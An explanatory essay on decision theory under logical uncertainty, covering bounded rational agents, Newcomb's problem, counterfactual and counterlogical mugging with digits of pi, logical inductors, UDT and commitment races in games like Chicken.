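Suppose one option pays 1/2, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent runs into a contradiction. If it knows it will take the first option, the second is worth more, so it should take the second. But if it knows it will take the second, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the first. A boundedly rational agent gets 0 every time it tries the second option, so any hypothesis that predicts more for that option fails its tests, and the agent learns to take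 the 1/2.

The agent never has to work out what one option would have paid in the rounds when it took the other, so it doesn't need a logical counterfactual. The same method also solves Garrabrant's repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of $10 is right every time the agent tests it, so the agent can't reject it forever. The tests make the agent try different options, as forced exploration would, but without a source of randomness.

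Research on repeated choice usually judges an agent by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what another option would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard partly because of a version of Newcomb's problem in which always taking one box earns 0.75 a round and always taking both earns 0.25. The one-boxer has regret because it could have earned another 0.25 by taking both boxes after the prediction was made, while the two-boxer has none. An agent that minimizes regret therefore earns a third as much as one that always takes one box. A boundedly rational agent learns to take one box in the standard problem because doing so reliably earns a high reward.

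The theory does less well against a predictor that can't foresee individual choices. In the earlier game with the two bills, the agent also gets $100 times p, where p is the predictor's credence that the agent will take the $5. A hypothesis that can calculate p can recommend the $10 bill, promise 10 + 100p dollars, and be right every time. By the theory's theorem on guaranteed payoffs, the agent must then earn at least that much on average, which it can do only by taking the $10 in nearly every round. As with the exploring agent, p then falls towards 0, and the agent ends up with about $10 a round instead of the roughly $105 it could get by always taking the $5. The theory avoids defining counterfactuals, but it doesn't prevent this loss, because the agent still treats the prediction as fixed in each round.

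### When two such agents meet

Two boundedly rational agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents' play can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed choice. With the earlier payoffs, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the possible outcomes include steady cooperation, which pays 2 each; taking turns to defect, which pays 1.5 each on average; and defecting nearly all the time.

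The proof shows how cooperation survives. Suppose both agents usually cooperate and each estimates its reward at 1.5. An agent has to test the hypothesis that defecting earns a reward of 3, but the agents coordinate so that the other player defects during every test. The tested agent then earns only 1, which is less than the hypothesis predicted, and both agents go back to cooperating.

The theorem shows that rational agents of this type could cooperate, which matters because some common learning methods always end in defection here. But the two agents in the proof have matching schedules for their tests. The theorem doesn't establish that agents built separately would arrive at such schedules, so it leaves open whether they would cooperate.

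### One decision at a time

None of this helps the owner of a single ticket on the remote digit. Both requirements concern the long run, so an agent can choose arbitrarily badly for any finite number of rounds and still meet them. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on an open conjecture, and that their agent has to learn to bet 50–50 on digits of pi but needn't start out that way. They also leave open whether the standard could be strengthened to require coherent credences like a logical inductor's.

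Testing is also as dangerous as forced exploration. The agent must keep testing a hypothesis that recommends a ruinous option for as long as the hypothesis predicts a high reward. The theory assumes that each failed test loses at most 1 and that there will always be another round.

Whether these defects are serious depends on whether one-off decisions are the right thing to study. Demski and the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy debated this in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Kosoy argues that decision theorists go wrong by giving an agent a finished model of its situation and asking only what it should choose. A real agent has to learn its model, and learning normally takes a sequence of experiences. If an agent believes that Omega predicts well, it must have got that belief from somewhere. Kosoy therefore considers repetition the natural way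 to study Newcomb's problem, and says that any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards) will then learn to take one box because doing so earns more money.

Not every agent learns to one-box through repetition if the predictor responds to the agent's general policy and can't foresee each action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that a common class of learning agents can settle only on policies that still look best once the agent is following them. These agents can't settle on one-boxing whenever an unexpected switch to both boxes would pay more, as in the game with the two bills.

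Kosoy's own proposal is that agents learn incomplete models, which predict some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent works out the payoff each model guarantees in the worst case it allows, and acts on the model with the best guarantee. Kosoy applies this to a blackmail problem about termites, and the same reasoning covers the investor who receives a message about a possible scandal. In one model, the scandal happens 0.4% of the time whatever the investor does, so an investor that refuses to pay loses no more than $0.6 million on average. In another, no scandal follows if the investor pays after a message. This model fits everything the investor sees, but it doesn't specify how often messages arrive, so in its worst case there is no message and the investor loses $150 million. The investor therefore acts on the first model and refuses to pay.

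Aryal and colleagues have built a small working agent based on this approach. In an environment where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. But the agent starts with a model of the type of environment it is in, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could discover a predictor by itself. The tests also don't involve uncertainty about logical facts.

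Counterfactual mugging is hard to learn to handle by repetition because the agent never observes what Omega would have done had the coin landed the other way. Kosoy suggests letting the agent make binding commitments, which would make Omega's response observable, but doubts that every sophisticated agent should have to solve this problem. Demski worries that the agent would commit to something foolish before it had learned enough. Kosoy replies that commitments could expire.

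### Practising in thought

Demski agrees that decision theory has to include learning, but thinks an agent can learn from more than its own history. In the exchange under Finnveden's essay, he describes a predictor that is much slower than the agent. Kosoy answers that if the predictor learns from past choices, the agent will see that taking one box for long enough gets the box filled. Demski then supposes that the agent meets the predictor so rarely that it cares more about the extra $1,000 now than about the next million. Kosoy replies that such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers the immediate gain.

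Demski doesn't think impatience is the issue. If the predictor has the agent's source code and can study similar cases before the first round, an agent disposed to take one box would find a full box in that round. The same goes for the last such problem an agent expects to face, where it has no future rewards to protect.

Kosoy objects that an agent much more powerful than its predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so it is odd to assume that the predictor will be right. The agent would also have to know that the predictor is accurate when it first meets it. It might learn this by dealing with many predictors in turn, but that would again make the problem a repeated one. Demski replies that the agent has no reason to make itself unpredictable. It could spend part of its thinking time on smaller versions of the problem and learn from them that it is sometimes better to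 decide early, while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning.

Kosoy is right that an agent needs some grounds for believing it faces a predictor, but as Demski argues, those grounds needn't come from having faced the same choice before. Kosoy has since adopted a version of Demski's idea, in which the agent spends computing time on thought experiments instead of going through repeated encounters. But Kosoy has only vague ideas about how agents could learn to interpret one another's source code when each pair meets only once.

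Practising in thought would help the ticket holder, who can calculate thousands of nearer digits of pi, place imaginary bets on them and find that 1/2 is a good credence. But the ticket holder has to decide which cases to practise on. That is easy for pi, where nearer digits are the right cases, and much harder for P versus NP, where it isn't clear which settled conjectures count as similar. Demski acknowledges a related gap in his own approach. The best method he knows for learning to cooperate in repeated games needs a definite sequence of past rounds, and an agent that learns from similar cases anywhere in logic doesn't have one.

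## Should an agent act on a logical fact it has just learned?

If the owner of the ticket on the remote digit of pi could calculate the digit effortlessly, it would make sense to do so before deciding, since acting on the result could only help. But in counterlogical mugging, which is counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, agents that act on such a result seem to end up poorer on average. The dispute is over whether an agent that has calculated how the coin fell should behave as if it hadn't.

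Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) poses a problem based on the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says it has found that the digit is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 if the digit were even.

It matters who can calculate the digit, and when. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the agent has to settle on a way of deciding before it can calculate the digit, but it can check the digit by the time Omega asks for money. In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Omega doesn't know the digit either when it commits itself to the rules. Without a condition like this, Omega could look up digits in advance, make the offer only for even ones and collect $100 every time. Nesov rules this out by assuming that Omega plays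 whatever the digit is. Judged before it learns the digit, even an agent that doubts this assumption should pay unless it is more than 98% sure that Omega is cheating, because a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average against an honest Omega and loses $100 against a cheating one.

### Writing a successor

Suppose an agent can't yet calculate the digit, and someone asks it to write a program that will face Omega in its place. The program will have enough computing power to calculate the digit, and the agent will keep whatever the program wins or loses. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the agent only has to decide whether the program should pay. Making it pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, as it was with the physical coin, so the agent writes a program that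 pays, even though it knows the program may first prove that the digit is even. The bet is favourable whenever the agent's credence in an odd digit is above 1/101, or about 1%.

An agent that would refuse to pay after calculating the digit therefore has a reason, before calculating it, to replace itself with one that would pay. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* adds that the agent that refuses would do worse at this problem as it got smarter, and that no agent should have to wish it were dumber. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study more generally when agents keep their properties over time, and sketch some results for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of UDT.

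The argument assumes that the agent bets on a digit of pi as it would on a coin. Anyone who rejects that assumption has to say how else the agent should bet. A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns what kind of AI to write before learning the digit, whereas the agent facing Omega already knows it. In the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, its author says this kind of reasoning is very likely right for deciding what kind of AI to write. But Wei Dai was asking which decision theory to follow oneself, which the author thinks is a much harder question.

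### Paying because 2 + 2 = 4

Wei Dai's own version, from 2012, makes it easier to see what an agent gives up by paying. One machine cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and, because it is odd, gives the paperclip machine control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, the staple machine would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple machine now asks the paperclip machine to hand over control, because both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. The swap would have raised the expected number of paperclips from 5 billion to 5 × 10^19. But if the paperclip machine agrees now, it gives up all 10^10 paperclips in return for paperclips in a case that it can prove was impossible.

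Wei Dai asks how much logical knowledge the machines should set aside when working out what deal they would have made, and what that deal would have been if they hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. The practical worry was about two people building an AI together, who could fix the weight of each person's goals now or leave the AI to work out a fair bargain later, when it knows more.

Nesov defended paying in 2009, but a comment on the 2012 essay gives a principled reason to refuse. UDT works with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent learns from an observation only where it is in that collection. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns that it is in a tails world, but the heads worlds keep their weight in the collection. A calculation, however, changes what the agent thinks is in the collection. Once the agent finds that the digit is even, it has no odd-digit worlds left in which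 a copy of it could collect $10,000. Nesov tentatively answers "don't pay up".

This explains well how the two coins differ, but not whether the difference should affect the decision. If the universe is deterministic, a tossed coin could only have landed the way it did, yet an agent using UDT still pays because its prior gave the other result a weight of 1/2. Anyone who accepts that is already willing to lose money for a world that may never have been possible. To treat the two coins differently, an opponent has to argue that such a world is worth paying for because it can be described without contradiction.

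An agent that is willing to pay must still decide what odds to use. Suppose Omega uses the first digit of 2^65,536, which is 2. It asks the agent for $10 because 2 is even. If the digit had been odd, it would have given $9 to an agent that would pay in the even case. If the agent treats the two cases as equally likely, paying has an expected value of −$0.50. But by Benford's law, a pattern found in the first digits of many large numbers, an odd first digit has a probability of about 61%, and paying is then worth about $1.57. Because the agent now knows the digit, it has to set the odds by working out what it would have believed without the calculation, and how much of its other mathematics it would still have known.

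### Winning both ways

Before Nesov wrote up the problem in 2009, Wei Dai had argued in a discussion with him that an agent could do better than always paying. When Omega asks for the money, the agent should calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict how the agent would respond to a request, so it simulates the agent. The simulated agent calculates the digit, finds that it is odd and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000.

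Nesov replied that such a simulation doesn't show what the agent would do if the digit were even, which is what Omega wants to know. To find out, Omega has to edit the agent's program before running it, inserting the answer "no" wherever the program would calculate whether the digit is odd. The edited program contains no contradiction and runs normally, but it doesn't pay, so the real agent gets nothing.

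The table gives the payoffs of each policy. The averages treat the digit as equally likely to be odd or even.

| Policy | Digit even | Digit odd, unedited simulation | Digit odd, edited simulation | Average, unedited | Average, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if odd | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

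Compared with always paying, Wei Dai's policy gains $50 if Omega simulates the unedited agent to make its predictions, and loses $4,950 if Omega simulates an edited version. An agent should therefore always pay unless it is more than 99% sure that the simulation is unedited.

In a later comment on Nesov's essay, Wei Dai found another reason to pay. If the agent's calculation comes out even, either the digit is even and Omega is really asking for money, or the digit is odd and the agent is the edited copy inside Omega's simulation, where the calculation would come out even anyway. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit. If it is the copy, paying earns the original agent $10,000. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the agent to care about impossible worlds. The agent can believe that the digit could not have been different and still be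 unsure what it is.

But this works only if Omega runs something the agent could mistake for itself. If Omega predicts the agent by proving a theorem about its program or using a rough model, the agent can't be a copy that Omega is running, so it has no reason to distrust its arithmetic.

### The charge that the problem is undefined

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that Omega's question has no answer. If the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what the agent would have done if it had checked and found the digit even. But an agent that checked correctly would have found it odd. Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if it miscalculated, but that is a question about a faulty agent.

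Editing the program gives an answer, but the answer depends on where Omega makes the edit. A commenter on Nesov's essay asks what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in the usual way adds 30 and 8 and gets 38. Someone who multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3 and still gets 39.

Agents can differ similarly in how they calculate pi. Suppose the digit is odd and two agents each follow the policy of paying only if they find an odd digit. One uses an ordinary routine, which Omega finds and edits, so that agent gets nothing. The other has disguised its routine so well that Omega misses it, so that agent gets $10,000. The two would behave identically in every situation they could actually meet.

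Wei Dai concludes that Omega's prediction is more or less arbitrary, because it depends on the details of Omega's own program. An agent that knew those details, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself in whatever way produced the reward. If a decision theory had to handle every problem of this kind, agents would sometimes want to abandon any decision theory they used. This also weakens the successor argument, which says that a decision theory is flawed if an agent using it wants to replace itself.

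The difficulty is worse for simpler facts. Nesov was asked whether he would still pay if Omega used the parity of 1 or 0 instead of a digit of pi. He held that an agent could in principle consider the opposite parity there too, but conceded that doing so would be hard because so much of what an agent knows depends on such facts.

One proposed repair is for Omega to compare proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, because their premise is false. Omega believes whichever has the shorter proof. If the agent always pays, the first statement has a short proof from the agent's code, while any proof of the second requires the long calculation of the digit. Omega therefore predicts that the agent would pay. This rule gives the wrong result if someone discovers a very short proof that the digit is odd,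 since no agent could then ensure that the proof of its paying is shorter. A possible answer is to count a fact as a logical coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent.

A more natural fix is for Omega to tell the simulated agent that the digit is even and see whether it pays. Wei Dai notes that this test has a definite result, because Omega only has to run the agent's program on a particular message. But an agent that can check whether the message is true can also distinguish a test from a real request. It can pay when the message is false and refuse when it is true, so it again gets the reward without ever really paying.

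The same loophole affects a logical version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega reports the digit's parity, asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on hearing the opposite report. An agent that always pays earns $9,900 whatever the digit is. Supporters of paying take this to show that the impossible case can matter even to an agent that knows the digit. But an agent that checks the report and pays only when it is false gets the full $10,000.

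### Predictors that don't know the digit

These problems arise because Omega has to consider a value of the digit that it knows to be false. They disappear if Omega makes its prediction before it can calculate the digit.

Suppose that, at first, neither Omega nor the agent has enough computing power to learn anything about the digit. Omega sets p equal to its credence that the agent will pay $1 given that the digit is even. Later, both can calculate the digit. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $1. An agent that reliably pays can expect 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, while one that reliably refuses can expect nothing.

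Omega needs only an ordinary conditional credence about a digit it doesn't know, so it doesn't have to edit a program or lie to a simulation here. The agent can't win in both cases by calculating the digit first, because Omega's credence is about what the agent will do when the digit really is even. But an agent that has proved the digit is even still has to decide whether to hand over a dollar when doing so can no longer benefit it.

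Demski and Garrabrant describe their game with high and low cards as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Suppose Alice's card is determined by a calculation that neither player can predict. When she sees a low card, she learns a logical fact, since the calculation could not have produced a high one. But Bob hasn't seen the card, so what he infers when she hides it depends on what she would do with each card. We can analyze this with ordinary game theory, without working out what would follow from a false theorem. Alice's best policy is still to hide a low card if Bob can reason perfectly about her habits, but she has much less reason to hide it if he can't.

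Nesov also suggested making the problem well defined by treating the position of the digit as random. If Omega might equally have picked position 10,001, where the digit is 5, the agent can say what it would have done with an odd digit. But this puts a physical coin back into the problem, so the agent no longer has to act against a theorem. The version with an ignorant Omega is a better test because it keeps the logical coin. It shows that the objection that the problem is undefined applies to some descriptions of Omega, not to the choice itself.

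### The cost of knowing a hidden bit

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how an agent that uses a logical inductor fails at a problem of this kind. The agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows the value of a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A predictor does not know the bit but is otherwise far more powerful than the agent. The predictor can foresee when the agent will explore, which removes the earlier difficulty with exploration, and it knows exactly what the agent would do given either value of the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the predictor's credence that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

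| Choice if the bit is 0 | Choice if the bit is 1 | Payoff if 0 | Payoff if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $5 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| $5 | $10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which averages $57.50. But the agent knows the bit when it chooses. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, and taking the $10 earns it $5 more. When the bit is 1, the prediction is about what it would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer change. So the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time and averages about $10.

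The agent faces this choice repeatedly with new bits, and repetition doesn't correct the mistake, because each comparison between the two bills is accurate. Before it learns the next bit, it would rather commit to taking the $5 whenever the bit is 0. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, since the agent would want to modify itself to use a different one.

Garrabrant thinks this pattern is common and central to poker, though the example may look contrived. People with nothing to hide sometimes decline to answer a question, even though this does them some social harm, so that declining won't give them away when they do have a secret.

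Each of Garrabrant's bits is a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, with a truth value set at random. Both values are possible, so the objection to paying because 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't apply, but the agent still fails. Its inductor treats a newly learned bit just as it treats a newly proved theorem, by moving to new prices. An agent with a Bayesian prior could follow UDT and would get the $57.50, but a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, as the discussion of its prices showed.

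### An attempt to supply the missing prior

Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors*, written after the paper on logical induction came out, defines a logical inductor that never sees any theorems. Each day its credences form a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each place in the string can stand for a sentence of arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Conditioning each day's distribution on the theorems published by that day gives a logical inductor for arithmetic, and conditioning on the theorems of a different theory gives one for that theory.

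This seemed to fix both defects that had made ordinary logical inductors unsuitable. Conditional credences can no longer exceed 100 percent, because the inductor has a proper distribution every day. Before anyone conditions it on theorems, the distribution also resembles what an agent might believe before learning any arithmetic.

Garrabrant used the universal inductor to design an agent with two parts. One part produces a list of theorems. The other chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every list the first part might produce. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to the universal inductor. The agent then takes the action that the policy assigns to the actual list. As with UDT, the theorems affect the action but not the choice of policy.

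The design fails because the universal inductor's uncertainty about which theory the string describes doesn't make it uncertain about what a calculation will return. Suppose the string begins with the binary digits of pi. A short program can generate all of them, while a string that matches pi for a million places and then departs from it generally takes a longer program, because the program has to specify the departure. A universal inductor gives more weight to strings with short programs, so after enough digits a powerful one assigns high probability to the rest of pi and can predict later digits correctly without having been given any axioms.

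The agent was supposed to consult this prior to find out how likely the other value of the digit had seemed. If the digit is even, the prior may give an odd digit a credence of only 0.5%. The policy of paying is then worth

0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50,

so the agent refuses. This does no harm if Omega simulates the agent with its prior intact. Had the digit been odd, the prior would have been nearly certain of that, so agreeing to pay for an even digit would have cost almost nothing in expectation and Omega would have sent the $10,000. It does cost the agent money when Omega has to choose p before either of them can calculate the digit, because Omega can foresee that the agent will refuse if the digit is even.

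An inductor can't predict a digit that is too distant for it to calculate, so after running for only a short time it would still give such a digit a credence of about 1/2. But if it has run for too short a time, its credences about everything else in the problem, including how Omega will respond, may also be poor. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the agent should ignore enough logic to give Omega the money, but not so much that it fails to understand the structure of the problem and does something random. That may be feasible for the trillionth digit of pi. For the third digit, *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* suggests that an agent might as well keep its money. An agent whose prior was uncertain enough about that digit to recommend paying would probably not understand the offer.

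## Which logical facts should an agent's policy ignore, and for how long?

Under a usable form of logical updatelessness, an agent's policy must ignore enough logical facts to keep the gains of commitment, but not so many that the agent can't understand Omega's offer.

### Gains that need no gamble

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes two kinds of case where an agent does better by deciding as its earlier self would have wanted. In "all-upside" cases, the agent benefits in the situation it is actually in. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor so slow that the agent can simulate it. If the agent runs the simulation before choosing, it will take both boxes whatever the prediction was. The predictor can foresee this from how the agent generally works, so it leaves box B empty. An agent that decides to take only box B before running the simulation gets the million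 dollars.

Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case because the benefit goes to a version of the agent for whom the coin fell the other way. Whether this is a good trade depends on the prior. In the all-upside case, the agent can see that one box is better without assigning a probability to a digit of pi, so its lack of a good logical prior matters much less.

Demski illustrates the difficulty with a mugging based on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number is near 10^100. Omega asks for $100 because it is composite. Had it been prime, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay in the composite case. By the credences given earlier, such a number has a 1 in 230 chance of being prime before any testing, so a policy of paying loses about $56 on average. Once the agent has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors, the chance rises to 1 in 61 and the policy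 gains about $65 on average. After a complete test, it loses $100. The right answer therefore depends on how many tests the agent counts as part of its prior, and Demski sees no natural cutoff.

A commenter tried to draw the line by proof length. The agent searches only short proofs, Omega searches medium ones, and finding the value of the logical coin takes a long one. The agent then pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. For all it knows, a medium-length proof settles the coin, in which case Omega would reward every agent. An agent too weak to calculate the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to calculate. Demski replied that an agent with a logical inductor could guess from experience that the coin is hard to calculate. It could then think briefly, choose a policy and stick to it, but it would still have to decide how long to think.

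### Choosing in advance what to use

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no theory can remove this trade-off. An agent that might face a mugging over the trillionth digit of pi does better if its response doesn't depend on the digit, but it needs the digit if a quiz host asks for it. If the agent knew that only these two situations could arise, it could commit to using the digit in the quiz and ignoring it in the mugging. Usually, though, it can't list the situations it will face or say which facts will matter in them.

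An agent that learned everything and then decided which facts to use could still be exploited by an opponent who could predict that decision, because the decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be updateless again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory preceded UDT, objects that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees and says the problem is deciding which actions should depend on which facts. The agent has to settle this using its prior, before it can know whether it has chosen well, and agents with different priors will choose differently. So even though the agent doesn't have to avoid information, it still relies on a prior that may be poor.

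### Racing to commit

The trade-off gets worse when two such agents meet. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve.

Suppose a driver loses nothing if only the other swerves, 1 if only it swerves, and 10 in a crash. A driver that waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other has committed to going straight, and so lose 1. A driver that immediately commits to going straight, believing there is a 5% chance that the other has done the same, expects to lose 0.5. If both reason this way, they crash and each loses 10.

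Thinking can hurt a driver as much as watching can, because a driver that works out that the other has committed will swerve, just as if it had seen the commitment. Both therefore have a reason to commit before they think much, when they know least about mathematics and about each other. A commenter on Soto's essay objects that what each program will do is already a logical fact, so neither can commit first. Soto answers that neither program knows that fact while it is still reasoning. Each program may believe that if it is bold, the other is more likely to give way.

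Yudkowsky thinks that only badly designed agents get caught in such races. Suppose two agents have to divide $10, and one of them considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, Yudkowsky thinks the first should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 then earns less than $5 on average, so committing to it early brings no advantage. He presents this as a property a solution should have, but doesn't derive it from a decision theory, and Wei Dai doesn't know how to generalize it. Another drawback is that two sides who sincerely disagree about what is fair will fail to agree about one time in six.

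Kosoy argues that no theory could do best against every opponent. In the game of Chicken, any sensible driver swerves for a boulder, but two copies of an ideal driver would have to share the advantage equally, perhaps by tossing a coin. The boulder therefore does better against the ideal driver than the ideal driver does against itself.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, aims to make failed bargaining less harmful. The agents agree to reduce the losses from conflict but to bargain as if those losses were unchanged. For example, the drivers might replace the crash with one that has a loss of 2, while still choosing as though the loss were 10. This leaves both at least as well off whatever strategies they use, but it doesn't determine which of them swerves.

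Another commenter on Soto's essay proposes a simpler policy of acting on every calculation but remaining updateless about observations. An agent with this policy never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses the gains from counterlogical mugging, but the commenter expects such cases to be rare. Soto replies that calculation and observation can't be sharply separated, and that other agents may still commit early to exploit anyone who follows this policy. The second objection is more serious, but an agent that updates on calculations swerves and loses 1 instead of crashing and losing 10. The proposal looks reasonable unless opponents can exploit the agent often enough for these small losses to add up.

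### Possibilities the agent overlooked

An agent that commits early may not have thought of everything that could happen. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a driver, Alice, who plays Chicken against a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She plans to drive straight no matter what it does, and expects it to swerve. When it drives straight instead, she considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

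An open-minded Alice gives this possibility the credence p that she now thinks she should have given it at the start, then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior. Always driving on loses her 10p on average, and swerving when the predictor drives on loses her 1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. She doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy, as she would if she conditionalized, so she would still drive on if p were 5%.

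A sane predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it drives straight ahead so that she will think of them. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing to this predictor. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and be safe from such exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, since an agent that never revises its prior will crash into any crazy predictor. They leave logical uncertainty to later work.

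### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) asks how long an agent should keep ignoring a single fact. In its example, Omega tosses one coin. It lands tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have given up the $100 on tails.

By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch that never happened. UDT keeps paying because, judged by its prior, each week's payment is as good a bet as the first. It also keeps paying if Omega keeps using the same digit of pi. Demski expects many readers to feel that the agent should eventually stop, but Wei Dai sees nothing wrong with paying. Another commenter points out that the case resembles a single mugging paid in instalments. Demski came to accept that the example mostly persuades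 people who already agree.

Lizard World is a better argument. Suppose an agent's prior gives credence 1/2 to being on Earth and 1/2 to being in a world run by lizards, who pay agents $1 million for having an updateful policy. In expectation, a policy of paying one counterfactual mugger on Earth gives up $500,000 from the lizards and gains only $2,475. UDT therefore refuses to pay on Earth, even when the agent can see that it is on Earth and an agent that conditionalized would have ruled out the lizard world.

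An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior will contain many worlds like this one. One commenter suggests that worlds rewarding a given action might cancel out those punishing it. Demski grants that some would, but expects that in many situations imaginary worlds would still influence an updateless agent more than its actual surroundings do.

### Letting each fact count eventually

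Demski states two conditions that would prevent this. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the credences it would have after conditionalizing on the first n pieces of information it receives.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t, the agent follows UDT using P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

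Learning-UDT requires the original prior and every later version of it to end up recommending the same actions. An agent using ordinary UDT can meet this requirement only if worlds like Lizard World don't keep affecting its choices. Eventual Learning changes the decision rule so that the agent ignores each fact for a while and then takes it into account.

Suppose an agent's policy ignores each new fact for ten weeks. If the agent learns in week 1 how Omega's coin fell, it pays ten times and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the policy always ignores the latest result, so the agent pays every time. It keeps the usual gains from updatelessness without paying forever because of one coin. With logical facts, the delay would also limit the damage from an early mathematical mistake, which would affect the agent's policy for ten weeks instead of forever.

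The condition doesn't say how long the delay should be, and an agent with no delay also satisfies it. The agent also has a reason to rewrite itself without the delay, because before the single coin is tossed, it would want its later self to keep paying. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and presents it mainly to show that UDT can fail to learn.

Wei Dai objects that a bad prior also harms agents that conditionalize. Such an agent might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. On this view, both kinds of agent need a better prior, and finding one is a task for philosophy. Demski replies that conditionalization usually lets evidence weaken strange hypotheses, whereas UDT keeps using their original weights. Wei Dai's god is a special case because nothing on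 Earth counts against it, while the agent in Lizard World has decisive evidence and still can't use it.

Another commenter argues that UDT can learn what it needs to if the prior includes the right possibilities. Demski responds with an example of a machine that gives equal credence to being in a universe where its proper goal is to make rainbows and being in one where its proper goal is to make puppies. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are the goal, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are the goal. The machine can see which universe it is in.

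| Policy | Expected value if each goal covers only its own universe | Expected value if each goal covers both universes |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever is the goal in this universe | 95 | 95 |

If each goal covers both universes, the machine makes rainbows even when it sees that puppies are its goal. The commenter doubts that such goals make sense. Demski agrees that many don't, but thinks a broad prior can't easily exclude them. For example, a goal could be about mathematical facts, some of which describe what happens in other universes.

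Soto objects to open-minded UDT on the grounds that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe. Demski wants agents to revise their priors as they work out which beliefs they endorse, but another agent could punish that revision. Demski hopes that an agent could accept some of Omega's offers and refuse others. Soto answers that, for any single fact, the agent must still either use it or ignore it. They seem to agree about this and disagree mainly about what to study next. Soto would look for updates that are safe in our particular world, while Demski still hopes for a general theory.

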